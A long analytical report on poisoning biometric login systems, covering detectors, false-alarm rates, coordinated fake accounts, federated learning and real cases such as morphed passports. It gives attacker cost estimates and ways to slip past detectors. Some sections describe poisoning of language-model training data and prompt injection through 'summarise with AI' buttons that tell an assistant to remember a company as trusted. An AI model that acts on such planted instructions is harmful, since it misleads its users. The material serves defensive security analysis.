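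An operator with millions of logins could measure a 0.3-point fall in accuracy but would struggle to explain it, because a new phone with a worse microphone might have the same effect. Attacks on templates are even harder to notice, because an attack that affects only $k$ of $N$ equally active accounts can lower average accuracy by at most $k/N$. For 100 accounts in a million, the largest possible fall is 0.01 percentage points, which would require locking every victim out.

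More detailed error rates don't do much to reveal an attack either. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, the system kept recognising the owner while an attacker shifted the face template. It also accepted unrelated strangers about as often as before, apart from a small rise with a trained classifier. It did accept the attacker more often, but an operator can't measure that rate without knowing whose face to test.

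### Detectors for accounts that contain two people

Cole et al. and Li et al. each built a detector that examines a new user's samples before the service completes the enrolment. If the detector finds signs that the samples came from two people, the service holds the enrolment for a human to investigate.

DEFEAT detects attacks on face recognition. It joins the numbers that FaceNet produces from two photographs in the same account and feeds them to a 25-layer neural network, which estimates the probability of an attack. DEFEAT combines this estimate with simpler measurements, such as the largest distance between any two photographs in the account and the distance to the nearest photograph in another account. It then finds the five most similar training examples and adopts their majority label.

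Cole and colleagues report that DEFEAT was more than 90% accurate when the attacker had replaced between one and five of ten photographs, and more than 99% accurate when the attacker had replaced close to half. This is a problem for the attacker, because the attack also works best at about half. DEFEAT wrongly flagged between 0% and 1.11% of normal cases. For photographs with plain backgrounds and randomly chosen attackers, the distance measurements alone caught every attack, so the neural network was needed mainly for photographs taken in varied settings.

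But each of the two collections of photographs contained fewer than 70 normal users, so even if DEFEAT raised no false alarms among them, its true false-alarm rate could easily be as high as 4%. A more serious problem is that DEFEAT may have partly learned to recognise the people whose accounts had been attacked, which would not help with a new customer. As the paper describes it, DEFEAT was trained on ten photographs of each person and tested on others of the same people. If an account was under attack, a pair of photographs was labelled as infected in the training data even when both showed the victim.

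A detector for voices needs a different design. Li and colleagues tried a network similar to DEFEAT's on voice accounts, and it caught 80.4% of attacked accounts but also flagged 37.0% of normal ones. Their own detector, Guardian, works as follows:

1. Guardian takes two of the user's ten recordings and arranges the 1,024 numbers that the voice network produces from them in a square grid, with alternate rows from each recording, so that corresponding numbers lie close together.
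2. A convolutional network, a type often used for pictures, processes small patches of the grid and estimates the probability of an attack.
3. Guardian repeats this with ten random pairs, then compares the ten probabilities with those of accounts in its training data. The majority among the 11 most similar accounts decides.

Testing several pairs matters because a random pair may contain two recordings of the same person. When half of ten recordings come from the attacker, only 25 of the 45 possible pairs, or 56%, mix the two voices. Guardian detected 45.8% of attacked accounts with a single pair and 95.2% with ten.

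When 5% of accounts were under attack, Guardian caught 95.2% of the attacked accounts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of normal ones. With 10% under attack, it caught 91.0% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. Both tests used a voice network that the attacker had already poisoned. An attacker who only intercepts enrolments would face a clean network, and on a clean Deep Speaker network Guardian caught 98.1% of attacked accounts and wrongly flagged 3.1% of normal ones. It did much worse on recordings from noisy settings, where it caught 83.1% and wrongly flagged 13.5%.

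Guardian also struggles when the two voices are very similar. Li and colleagues selected attackers who sounded so much like their victims that a simple similarity check, set to accept 95% of normal accounts, would accept the mixed account. Guardian caught 27% of these attackers under one measure of similarity and about 60% under another. Choosing an attacker of the same sex as the victim made no difference, so the resemblance has to be much closer than that. An attacker targeting one particular account can't count on such a resemblance, but one willing to target any of a million customers could look for those who sound most like him.

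Cloned voices are even harder for Guardian to detect. It caught only 13.6% of the accounts that contained them. DeepSonar, a separate detector for artificial voices, caught 93.9% with a false positive rate of 5.9%, but it caught only 5% of attackers who used their own voices. A service would therefore need both detectors. If their false alarms were independent, together they would flag about 11% of normal users.

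### False alarms when attacks are rare

Guardian's recall is 95.2% and its false positive rate is 5.7%, but normal users may outnumber victims by thousands to one, so most of the people it flags could be normal users. If a million people enrol and an attacker alters 100 of the enrolments, Guardian would flag about 95 of those and about 57,000 normal users. The figures in the table are correct only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same when attacks are rarer than in the tests.

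| Attacked among 1 million | Attacks flagged | Normal users flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 (0.01%) | 95 | 57,000 | 0.17% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 952 | 56,900 | 1.6% |
| 50,000 (5%) | 47,600 | 54,200 | 47% |

More than half the alarms are false even at the 5% share that Li and colleagues used. With 100 attacked accounts, only one alarm in 600 is real, and the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real.

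Part of the problem comes from how Li and colleagues trained Guardian. If 5% of the training examples are attacked accounts, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate. They therefore collected attacked accounts from four separately trained voice networks, which raised the ratio of attacked to normal accounts from 1:20 to 1:5. This increased recall from 26.6% to 95.2%, but also increased the false positive rate from 0.6% to 5.7%. With 100 attacks among a million enrolments, Guardian trained without this step would flag about 27 attacks and 6,000 normal users. It would miss far more attacks, but each alarm would be more than twice as likely to be real.

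The burden of false alarms depends on how the service responds to them. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, since Guardian takes about a quarter of a second per user and one machine could check a million enrolments in under three days. Human review would take much longer, because at two minutes per alarm, 57,000 alarms would take 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. A bank could instead ask every flagged user to enrol again on a different connection. This would inconvenience 57,000 people, but it would defeat an attacker who controls only the home router, and nobody would have to decide which alarms were real.

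### The direction of template updates

Lovisotto and colleagues designed a check for attackers who change a template after enrolment. Normal changes in a face tend to move new samples away from the centre of the template in various directions, while an attacker has to keep moving towards his own face. If $c$ is the centre of the template and $x_i$ is a newly added sample, the direction of the update is $d_i=c-x_i$. The system compares each update with the next one:

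$$\cos\theta=\frac{d_i\cdot d_{i+1}}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_{i+1}\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means both samples lie in the same direction. If the value exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious samples.

The researchers compared false faces with more than 1.1 million normal updates, including those of users who aged, turned their heads, grew beards or put on glasses. They report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of normal updates flagged. Across all these changes, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%, depending on the face network. It was higher for glasses alone, at 11.3% to 14.6%, because glasses, especially sunglasses, also move every new sample in one direction.

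False alarms do little harm here, because the system can quietly discard a sample and still let the user log in. They mainly affect people whose appearance has undergone a lasting change, since their template may fail to adapt.

According to the paper, the check caught more than 99% of attacks at the second false face, when the system still accepted the attacker's own face less than 6% of the time. Unless the first steps of an attack are easier to detect than later ones, this is hard to reconcile with the error rates, because one comparison that misses at least 5% of attacks can't catch 99% of them. The 6% comes from a system that compares faces with the average sample. If a system uses the closest sample instead, a single false face is often enough for the attack to succeed, before there are two updates to compare.

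An attacker might also avoid the check by letting the owner log in between visits, so that no two false faces are consecutive. The tests used unbroken sequences of false faces, so they don't show whether this would work.

### Accounts that act together

An attacker with thousands of accounts has to operate them from somewhere, and social networks have used this to find accounts that look normal one at a time. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook ran on its own network and on Instagram. When it analyses logins, two accounts match if they log in from the same network address within a set time, such as an hour. If $A$ and $B$ are the two accounts' logins over a week, their similarity is

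$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two accounts with ten logins each, eight of which match, have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold, and accounts connected by a chain of links form a group.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and judged over 99% of the flagged accounts malicious, but nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. Login analysis alone found 564,000 accounts, of which Facebook's other systems had caught only 12,000. SynchroTrap caught hijacked accounts as well as fake ones. Among the accounts that staff reviewed for promoting malicious apps, 29% were fake, and attackers had taken over 64% from real users through malware or deception.

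Facebook's detection system could not catch groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because Facebook discarded them to avoid punishing innocent users. An attacker with 59 accounts could therefore run them all from one address without appearing in the results, although simpler rules might catch so many logins from one place. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) reports that detectors in general are more likely to find large coordinated groups than sophisticated single accounts, and that small, loosely coordinated groups may not provide enough information for detection.

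Small groups become easier to find once the operator knows one member. *In a World That Counts* (2015) describes a system that started from 955 known spam accounts and looked for others that had acted on the same videos in similar ways. It found about 24,000 more, or 25 for each known account. Reviewers checking by hand judged that all the accounts found through several known ones were fake, as were 98% of those found through only one. One of the groups had just 15 members. If an attacker has a few dozen accounts, carelessness with one could therefore be enough to expose the rest.

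Attackers can try to hide by spreading their accounts over more addresses and longer periods. Cao and colleagues prove that at most $\binom{w}{w/2}$ accounts can use one address over $w$ time slots without any two becoming too similar. For a week of one-hour slots, that is more than $10^{49}$ accounts, so the limit doesn't restrict anyone in practice. Their more useful argument is that the attackers they studied had to make their accounts act together, because they had few machines and sold followers and page likes to customers with deadlines. But someone who poisons a login system may have no deadline, and a separate home connection adds only about a cent to the price of each fake account.

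Facebook responded to better-disguised accounts by examining the accounts connected to them. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that computes more than 20,000 features for each account, many of them from its friends and their friends. An attacker can easily limit how many friend requests an account sends, but can't control how many its friends send unless they are fake too. Over two years, the system identified hundreds of millions of abusive accounts and reduced the number that had evaded Facebook's other defences by an estimated 27%. A bank has no network of friends to analyse, but shared devices or payments between customers might reveal some of the same structure.

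Facebook detects fake accounts on a large scale, but many remain. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts on Facebook every day and detects millions more, often within minutes. Facebook also acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts still made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and about 5% in the fourth.

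So at one of the world's largest services, fake accounts do reach the 5% share in Li and colleagues' experiment. But those accounts belong to many different owners, and a poisoning attack needs accounts that work towards one goal. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes one operation with more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that looked for victims of gift-card fraud. At a service with 100 million users, 500,000 accounts would be 0.5%. Social networks are easier to join than banks, so a bank's share of fake accounts should be much lower.

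Stricter detection would remove more fake accounts, but also more real ones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, which means that roughly 8 to 9% were mistakes. These figures cover all of Meta's rules, not only those on fake accounts.

### Encrypted aggregation

In federated learning, the operator may be unable to inspect the model change each device sends. A change can reveal something about the data behind it, so some systems use *secure aggregation*, which gives the server only the sum of the changes. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number. One device adds it to its change and the other subtracts it, so the secret numbers cancel in the sum.

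Suppose devices A, B and C have changes of 3, 5 and 4 to send. A and B share the secret number 10, A and C share 7, and B and C share 2.

| Device | Real change | What it sends |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 3 + 10 + 7 = 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 10 + 2 = −3 |
| C | 4 | 4 − 7 − 2 = −5 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 |

The server gets the correct total without learning that A's change was 3. Real systems do this for every number in the model, with secret numbers large enough to make each message look random. They also need a way to remove the leftover secrets of any phone that loses its connection halfway through.

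Secure aggregation protects honest users' privacy, but it hides the attacker equally well. If device C sent −1,000 instead of 4, the server would receive a strange total but couldn't tell which device had caused it. The standard versions of Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust don't work with secure aggregation because they need the individual changes. The server also can't directly limit the size of each change. It can rely on the app to limit its own change, which fails if the attacker has tampered with the app, or require a cryptographic proof that the hidden change is small enough, which takes extra computation.

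An operator can recover some information by adding up devices' changes in small groups. If a server splits 5,000 devices into 100 groups of 50 and one group's total is abnormal, the server can discard that group and look more closely at its members in later rounds. Smaller groups make attackers easier to find but give each honest user less privacy.

Secure aggregation doesn't hide which devices take part, when they connect or what addresses they use, so a service can still look for devices that act together, as SynchroTrap does with accounts, and check that each one is a genuine phone. Testing the shared model after every round would also reveal an availability attack, though probably not a backdoor whose trigger the operator can't guess.

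### Whether larger attacks are easier to catch

A larger attack gets more accounts flagged, even if each attacked account is less likely to be caught. Guardian's recall fell from 95.2% to 91.0% when the attacked share doubled from 5% to 10%, but in a million enrolments the number of flagged attacks would still rise from 47,600 to 91,000. Li and colleagues suggest that recall fell because a voice network trained on more attacked accounts learns to fit them better, which makes each one harder to distinguish.

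An operator can notice a large attack from the number of alarms, even when most of them are false. If a service has 100 million customers and 2% of them enrol each month, Guardian would flag about 114,000 of these 2 million people without an attack, and that number would rarely vary by more than 1,000 by chance. Each attacked account adds about 0.9 alarms on average, so around 1,100 attacks in a month would cause a rise that is unlikely to be due to chance. The operator would know that something was wrong, but not which accounts were affected.

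The normal rate also drifts, for instance when a popular new phone records voices differently. The table shows how long an attack would have to take to avoid attracting attention, first if the normal rate is constant and then if the operator ignores any rise of less than one percentage point.

| Accounts altered | Steady normal rate | Rises below one point ignored |
|---|---:|---:|
| 59 | Under a month | Under a month |
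| 100,000 (0.1%) | 7.6 years | 4.5 months |
| 5 million (5%) | 380 years | 19 years |

For attacks that alter enrolments, the evidence supports Li and colleagues' claim at 5%, well below their example of 50%. At 0.1%, it supports the claim only if the operator closely watches the number of alarms. It does not show any protection against an attacker who needs 59 accounts.

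## Reported attacks, and how deployed login systems take in new data

Public reports probably miss many small attacks, since an attack on 59 accounts could easily go unnoticed. These reports are still the best evidence of what attackers try outside the laboratory. Most concern systems that filter spam or answer questions. The closest case in identity checking involves passports.

### Spam reports and app ratings

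Gmail users can report messages that its spam filter misjudged, and the filter learns from these reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google researcher Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to exploit this by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. If they had succeeded, the filter would have let more spam through to other users.

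This may be the clearest public example of attackers trying to poison a model shared by a very large population. It shows that organised attackers will try this when they can profit from it. But Bursztein doesn't give the number of accounts or reports, or say whether the filter's accuracy changed, so we can't tell from this case whether attackers need a fixed number of reports or a fixed share.

Bursztein's main advice is to stop a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A service can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give less weight to each further example from the same user. Suppose that a filter trains on a million reports and an attacker needs to supply 1% of them. Ten accounts could do this by sending 1,000 reports each. With a cap of five reports per account, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts, which would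 cost about $600 at $0.30 each. A professional spammer could still afford that. Bursztein also warns that limiting what each account can do encourages attackers to get more accounts, and he thinks such limits helped to create the black market in them.

He recommends two checks before a new version of a filter goes live. The operator can run both versions on the same messages and measure how often they disagree, and can test the new one on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages. Like other tests of accuracy, these checks would probably miss a backdoor.

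Some attackers need neither fake nor compromised accounts. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the rankings. Many were presumably real people using their own accounts. Volunteers have since targeted AI systems. A Reddit group about poisoning AI training data, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. The number of owners who have joined is unclear.

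If all 46,000 followers took part with one account each, they would make up 0.046% of the accounts at a service with 100 million, at no cost to the organiser. Most of them probably only read the posts, but a cost estimate that multiplies the number of accounts by a market price leaves out any who volunteer.

### Text planted for language models

The largest recent campaign comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), which cites a count by the company NewsGuard. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

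Forty thousand articles is 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. But their trigger never appeared in honest text, whereas the Pravda network writes about subjects that other people also cover. The experiment by Graf and colleagues, which tried to shift a model's preferences without a trigger, is a better comparison. Poisoning 0.001% of the text moved the smallest model's preferences by three percentage points, and larger models kept less of the shift after fine-tuning. The 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of one monthly release of Common Crawl, which has about 2 billion pages.

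Developers also filter what they take from the archive. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. It completed one article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. For a Chinese network called Glassbridge, the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no articles, because the network's pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

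A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the test may miss some influence. It also can't measure the Pravda network's success, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the articles appeared. DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can remove such content from a model seems too strong, since Souly and colleagues greatly weakened one of their backdoors with about 100 clean examples.

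NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower figure, 5%. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, repeated them from two countries and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Those 34 all answered very specific questions on which reliable sources had published little. The researchers conclude that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation.

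Their result is better evidence about search than about training. The chatbots could search the web, and five months earlier Common Crawl had held only 37 of the English-language articles, so the models had probably learned little from them. An attacker also needs the fewest poisoned samples where there is a gap in the available information, because hardly any honest text contradicts them. The gaps could therefore be part of how a manipulation works rather than an alternative explanation.

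Many apparent cases of poisoning involve only search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes an article about a journalist who published a false web page ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain their models that fast, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a search. The Reddit group's best-known success, a false report of Donald Trump's death, also appeared in a search summary. Deleting the page would normally end the effect, but it wouldn't remove something a model had learned.

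Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that comes closer to poisoning a template. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise a page with AI. Pressing it opens the user's AI assistant with an instruction already filled in, to summarise the page and to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 real businesses. Free software was available to create the buttons.

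As with a face template, each successful attack changes one user's stored record. The attacker can show the same button to any number of people, but each of them has to press it. Microsoft doesn't report how many people pressed it or how many assistants stored the instruction. It found that success varied between assistants and over time.

Lists of real attacks can make poisoning look better documented than it is. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) includes among its "prominent real-world" cases an attack on software that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attack changed three quarters of the doses by an average of 93%, but the primer's own description shows that this was a laboratory study on an existing dataset. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (OECD, 2026) describes a covert trade in poisoning Chinese AI models, but its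 summary is AI-generated and gives no number of poisoned documents or accounts.

### Passports that two people can use

Criminals have already used something similar to the mixed template. Free software can merge portraits of two people into a *morph*, a single photograph that resembles both. If one of them applies for a passport with this photograph and the authority accepts it, the passport is genuine. Both people can then travel on it, because each looks enough like the photograph to pass a border guard or a face-recognition gate.

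In the enrolment experiments, the attacker replaced half of the victim's samples without the victim's knowledge. In the passport attack, the passport's owner willingly submits the photograph, so the attacker doesn't have to intercept anything. One photograph is enough, and it affects only one document, however many passports the country has issued.

Researchers described face morphing attacks in 2014. Busch (2022), in *Morphing Attack Potential*, reports that activists obtained a genuine German passport with a morphed photo in 2018. Criminal use in Slovenia seems to have begun in 2020, when police caught several passengers on one flight. They had passed through automatic gates before a Polish border guard noticed one of them. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* reports that the travellers wanted to claim asylum in Canada and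 had paid between €15,000 and €30,000. Police at Ljubljana's airport then found more than 40 cases in 12 months, according to Busch.

The total for Europe is uncertain. Border inspectors have found over 1,000 morphs, according to Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*. But Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies by the European research project iMARS. About half had never found a morph and the others had found one to five each, which implies a total of roughly 10 to 50. Both figures could be right if most cases occur on a few smuggling routes whose police didn't answer the survey. The count from the police in Ljubljana would have been outside the range of one to five.

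Ngan and Grother (2025) write in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that the known morphs were found through ordinary border and immigration checks, and that the number missed is hard to estimate without technical means of detection. People are poor at spotting morphs. In a study described in University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*, border guards compared a document photograph with a trusted live one and judged correctly 64.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Specialists in comparing faces reached 72.6%. If the guards' error rate were the same for genuine photographs, they would wrongly suspect about 3,500 of every 10,000 honest travellers.

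Detection software comes in two kinds. One examines a single photograph for traces of editing, and often fails when the criminal has used a merging program it wasn't trained on. The other compares the suspicious photograph with a trusted live one, and Ngan and Grother report that its accuracy varies less between merging programs. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported further progress. A bank that occasionally meets its customers in person could use the second approach to check each stored template against a photograph or recording made in the branch.

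Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the detector's threshold according to how many alarms their staff can investigate. An agency that receives 10,000 applications a day and has time to investigate 50 could accept a false positive rate of about 0.5%, and would have to tolerate the morphs the detector missed at that threshold. When the detector flags an application, they suggest, among other options, rejecting the photograph and asking the applicant for one from a trusted source. A login service could do the same by making flagged users enrol again.

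Controlling how the photograph is taken is more effective. Ngan and Grother prefer a live photograph in front of a trained official or, failing that, equipment that sends the picture straight to the agency and prevents anyone from replacing it. Germany adopted a law in 2020 requiring passport photographs to be taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits them digitally, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. Morphs in older passports can remain useful for years, because many countries issue passports for ten years and normal ageing makes it harder to tell a morph from an old photograph.

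Supervised enrolment also gives staff more power. An official who enrols 20 people a day handles about 5,000 a year, so one corrupt official could alter far more than the 59 templates that would matter if an attack needed a fixed number. Ngan and Grother say agencies should vet such staff and have photographs sent directly and securely to the issuing authority. Sending them this way limits tampering after the photograph is taken, but an official could still photograph the wrong person.

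### No public case against a login system's shared model

No public report appears to describe an attacker poisoning the shared model of a face or voice login system, or the population statistics behind a login risk score. How much this silence means depends on how often such an attack would become public. If a share $r$ of attacks becomes public and the attacks are independent, the chance that $n$ attacks produce no report at all is

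$$(1-r)^n$$

If half of all attacks became public, the chance that five attacks would all stay secret would be only 3%, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that few have happened. If 1% became public, there would still be a 5% chance of hearing about none of them after 298 attacks.

Banks probably notice most availability attacks, because customers complain when many of them are suddenly locked out. They probably miss most targeted attacks, because victims tend to report these as ordinary fraud. A bank that traced a fraud to poisoned data would have little reason to publish the finding. Even the blog post that made the Gmail attempts public gave no numbers.

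Researchers may not have looked very hard either. Kamel and colleagues, who searched the literature up to March 2026, write that data poisoning remains underexplored for audio and lacks standard tests. The history of morphs also suggests caution. A search for criminal cases in 2019 might have found none, even though researchers had published the method five years earlier. The first Slovenian cases surfaced because one guard was paying attention.

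The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that large-scale poisoning of login systems is not yet common. It can't show that the attack is difficult, because criminals may have easier ways into an account.

### What each design exposes

Phones and computers that keep templates on the device give a remote attacker little to alter. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Apple's Face ID and its fingerprint login, Touch ID, both update their templates and store them in a protected part of the device. Face ID asks for the passcode after five failed attempts, so an attacker can't test altered faces for long. But most current systems use the same threshold for accepting a face and for learning from it. Any sample that unlocks such a device may therefore also change the template, unless the system checks the sample's quality as well.

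When Lovisotto and colleagues wrote in 2019, Windows Hello required a PIN before it updated a template. This makes an attack on the template nearly pointless, because an attacker who knows the PIN can already log in. The only gain would be access that survives a change of PIN. Lovisotto and colleagues make a similar point about attackers who can feed any picture directly into the sensor's data. These attackers don't need to alter the template because they can log in at any time with a stored picture of the victim.

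Voice assistants don't retrain their networks at enrolment, so a false recording affects only the account it belongs to. Li and colleagues say commercial systems compare a new recording with a stored list of enrolment recordings, although they averaged the enrolment recordings in their own experiments. If Siri accepts anyone who matches one recording on its list, a single false recording would be enough to let an attacker in.

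An attacker can reach the shared model through enrolment if the operator later trains it on the recordings. Li and colleagues point out that operators typically retrain classifiers as users join and leave, and that each retraining gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned samples. A bank that buys a finished network and never retrains it on customers' data prevents this, but then depends entirely on how the supplier collected the training data.

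Server-side matching, in which the company stores the templates and compares faces or voices on its own computers, is more exposed to attack than matching on a device. The pictures usually come from the user's phone, which the service doesn't control. Ngan and Grother list remote enrolment among the reasons for concern about morphs, because applicants can submit manipulated photographs from their own devices. The company also keeps all the templates in one place, so one intruder or dishonest employee may reach all of them.

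Systems that score login risk learn from every accepted login. In the Telenor data, one more login noticeably changes an average user's history, but an attacker would need about 316,000 extra logins to give a browser a 1% share of the service's entire login history. If the service followed Bursztein's advice and counted at most ten logins from each account, the attacker would need at least 31,600 accounts, or nearly 1% of the 3.3 million users. At $0.30 each, these would cost about $9,500, although accounts at a telecommunications company are probably harder to open than that price implies.

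Under the formula that Wiefling and colleagues tested, the main effect of poisoning would be extra login checks for some honest users. Attackers would have more reason to target a score that treated common browsers as safe.

| Where the system learns | Who can alter the data | Users affected by one alteration | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face template on a phone (Face ID) | Someone at the sensor whose face it accepts, or who knows the passcode | One | Time with the phone |
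| Face template with a PIN before updates (Windows Hello) | Someone at the sensor who knows the PIN | One | The PIN |
| Voice template without retraining (Alexa, Siri) | Someone who can add or replace recordings at enrolment | One | Access at the right moment |
| Template on a company's server | The user's device, a fake sign-in page, or an intruder or employee at the company | One for each device or page visit, possibly all for an intruder | A deceived user, or access to the server |
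| Shared face or voice network | The supplier's staff and anyone whose data it collects | Potentially all | A way into the training data |
| One user's login history | Anyone who can log in as that user | One | A working login |
| Login habits within an organisation | People with accounts there | Potentially everyone in the organisation | Several accounts at one employer |
| Login statistics for the whole service | Anyone with an account | Potentially all, but only slightly | Many accounts and accepted logins |

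The number of accounts is the main limit on the attacker in only the last two rows. A service that planned only for attackers with many accounts would overlook most of the ways to alter what its login system learns. An attack in one row can also make an attack in another easier. An attacker who logs in normally with a stolen password for a few weeks could make their own device look familiar in the victim's history, and the service might then run fewer checks when the attacker tries to change the template.

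### What standards and practitioners say

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, but doesn't set a number of malicious accounts that a service must withstand. According to Hershkovitz, guidance from NIST and the US Department of Defense emphasises testing by people acting as attackers, independent tests of the most important systems, and careful checks on models and datasets from outside suppliers. These measures fit the row for the shared network, where a single supplier may serve many banks.

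NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, allow a service to use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a secret key. An attacker whose voice is in Ana's template would still need her phone or a way to register another. The guidelines also call for measures against false camera input when a service checks someone's identity remotely. Both rules are mainly meant to stop ordinary impersonation, but they also limit the damage from a poisoned template.

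Passport authorities have more specific advice. Ngan and Grother suggest combining several checks on each application:

- search all stored photographs for the same face under another name;
- compare the new photograph with the applicant's earlier ones;
- run both kinds of morph detector.

If several checks point to a morph, the agency can require the applicant to appear in person. An international standard for measuring how well face-recognition systems resist morphs was in its final draft in 2025. A login service could adapt the first check to look for one attacker's face or voice in many accounts, but that check would not detect an attacker who had altered only Ana's account.

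Practitioners' opinions about realistic attackers, such as those behind the ceilings in *Back to the Drawing Board*, are a weaker guide, because experience can mislead when an attack is hard to see. The typical answer in the iMARS survey was between zero and five morphs, but police at a single airport found more than 40 in a year. Most agencies in the survey had found their cases by eye, and some had found over a hundred photographs with other kinds of manipulation, so the low numbers might partly reflect what inspectors had learned to notice.

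### Other ways into one account

Stolen logins are cheap and plentiful. Flare's 2025 collection contains 18.7 million logs, and a log typically sells for about $10. An attacker who captures a session token through a fake sign-in page or a hijacked router may not have to pass a face or voice check.

Altering an enrolment from a hijacked router is much slower. On the earlier assumption that 2% of households enrol each month, an attacker needs about four routers for a year to alter one account, or 42 if only one person in ten accepts the false certificate. If renting a router cost $1 a year, altering one account would cost between $4 and $42, similar to the price of a log. But the attacker would have to wait and couldn't choose the victim, and many people would see the certificate warning and turn back. Someone who buys a log can search for the right service and use the login the same day.

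The most direct alternative to poisoning a voice template is cloning the person's voice. Kamel and colleagues compare the main attacks on voice login and conclude that cloned voices scale easily, work without access to the model and regularly deceive both people and machines. A convincing imitation now requires only seconds of recorded speech, down from hours. Another kind of attack adds calculated noise to a recording, but it often fails when the result is played through a loudspeaker to a microphone.

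The survey lists several large frauds as evidence of the danger. Criminals obtained €220,000 from a British energy executive in 2019 and about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 by imitating the voices of company directors. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with imitations of several executives. In each case, the criminals used convincing imitations to persuade a person to make a payment, so the frauds don't show how often imitated voices get past an automatic login check.

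Some newer voice systems use a language model to judge who is speaking. Kamel and colleagues say an attacker might be able to influence the model's decision by hiding spoken instructions in a recording. They present this as an emerging danger and report no real cases. An attacker who could do this would not need a cloned voice or a poisoned template.

Poisoning a template can give an attacker longer-lasting access than these methods. If Ana's bank notices a theft, it can change her password and cancel every session, which stops a stolen login or token from working. A better detector for artificial voices may stop a clone. But if an attacker has added his own voice to her template, changing the password doesn't remove it, and the detector has no artificial voice to find. He can keep using his voice wherever the bank accepts a voice alone, until Ana enrols again or the bank examines what it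 has stored.
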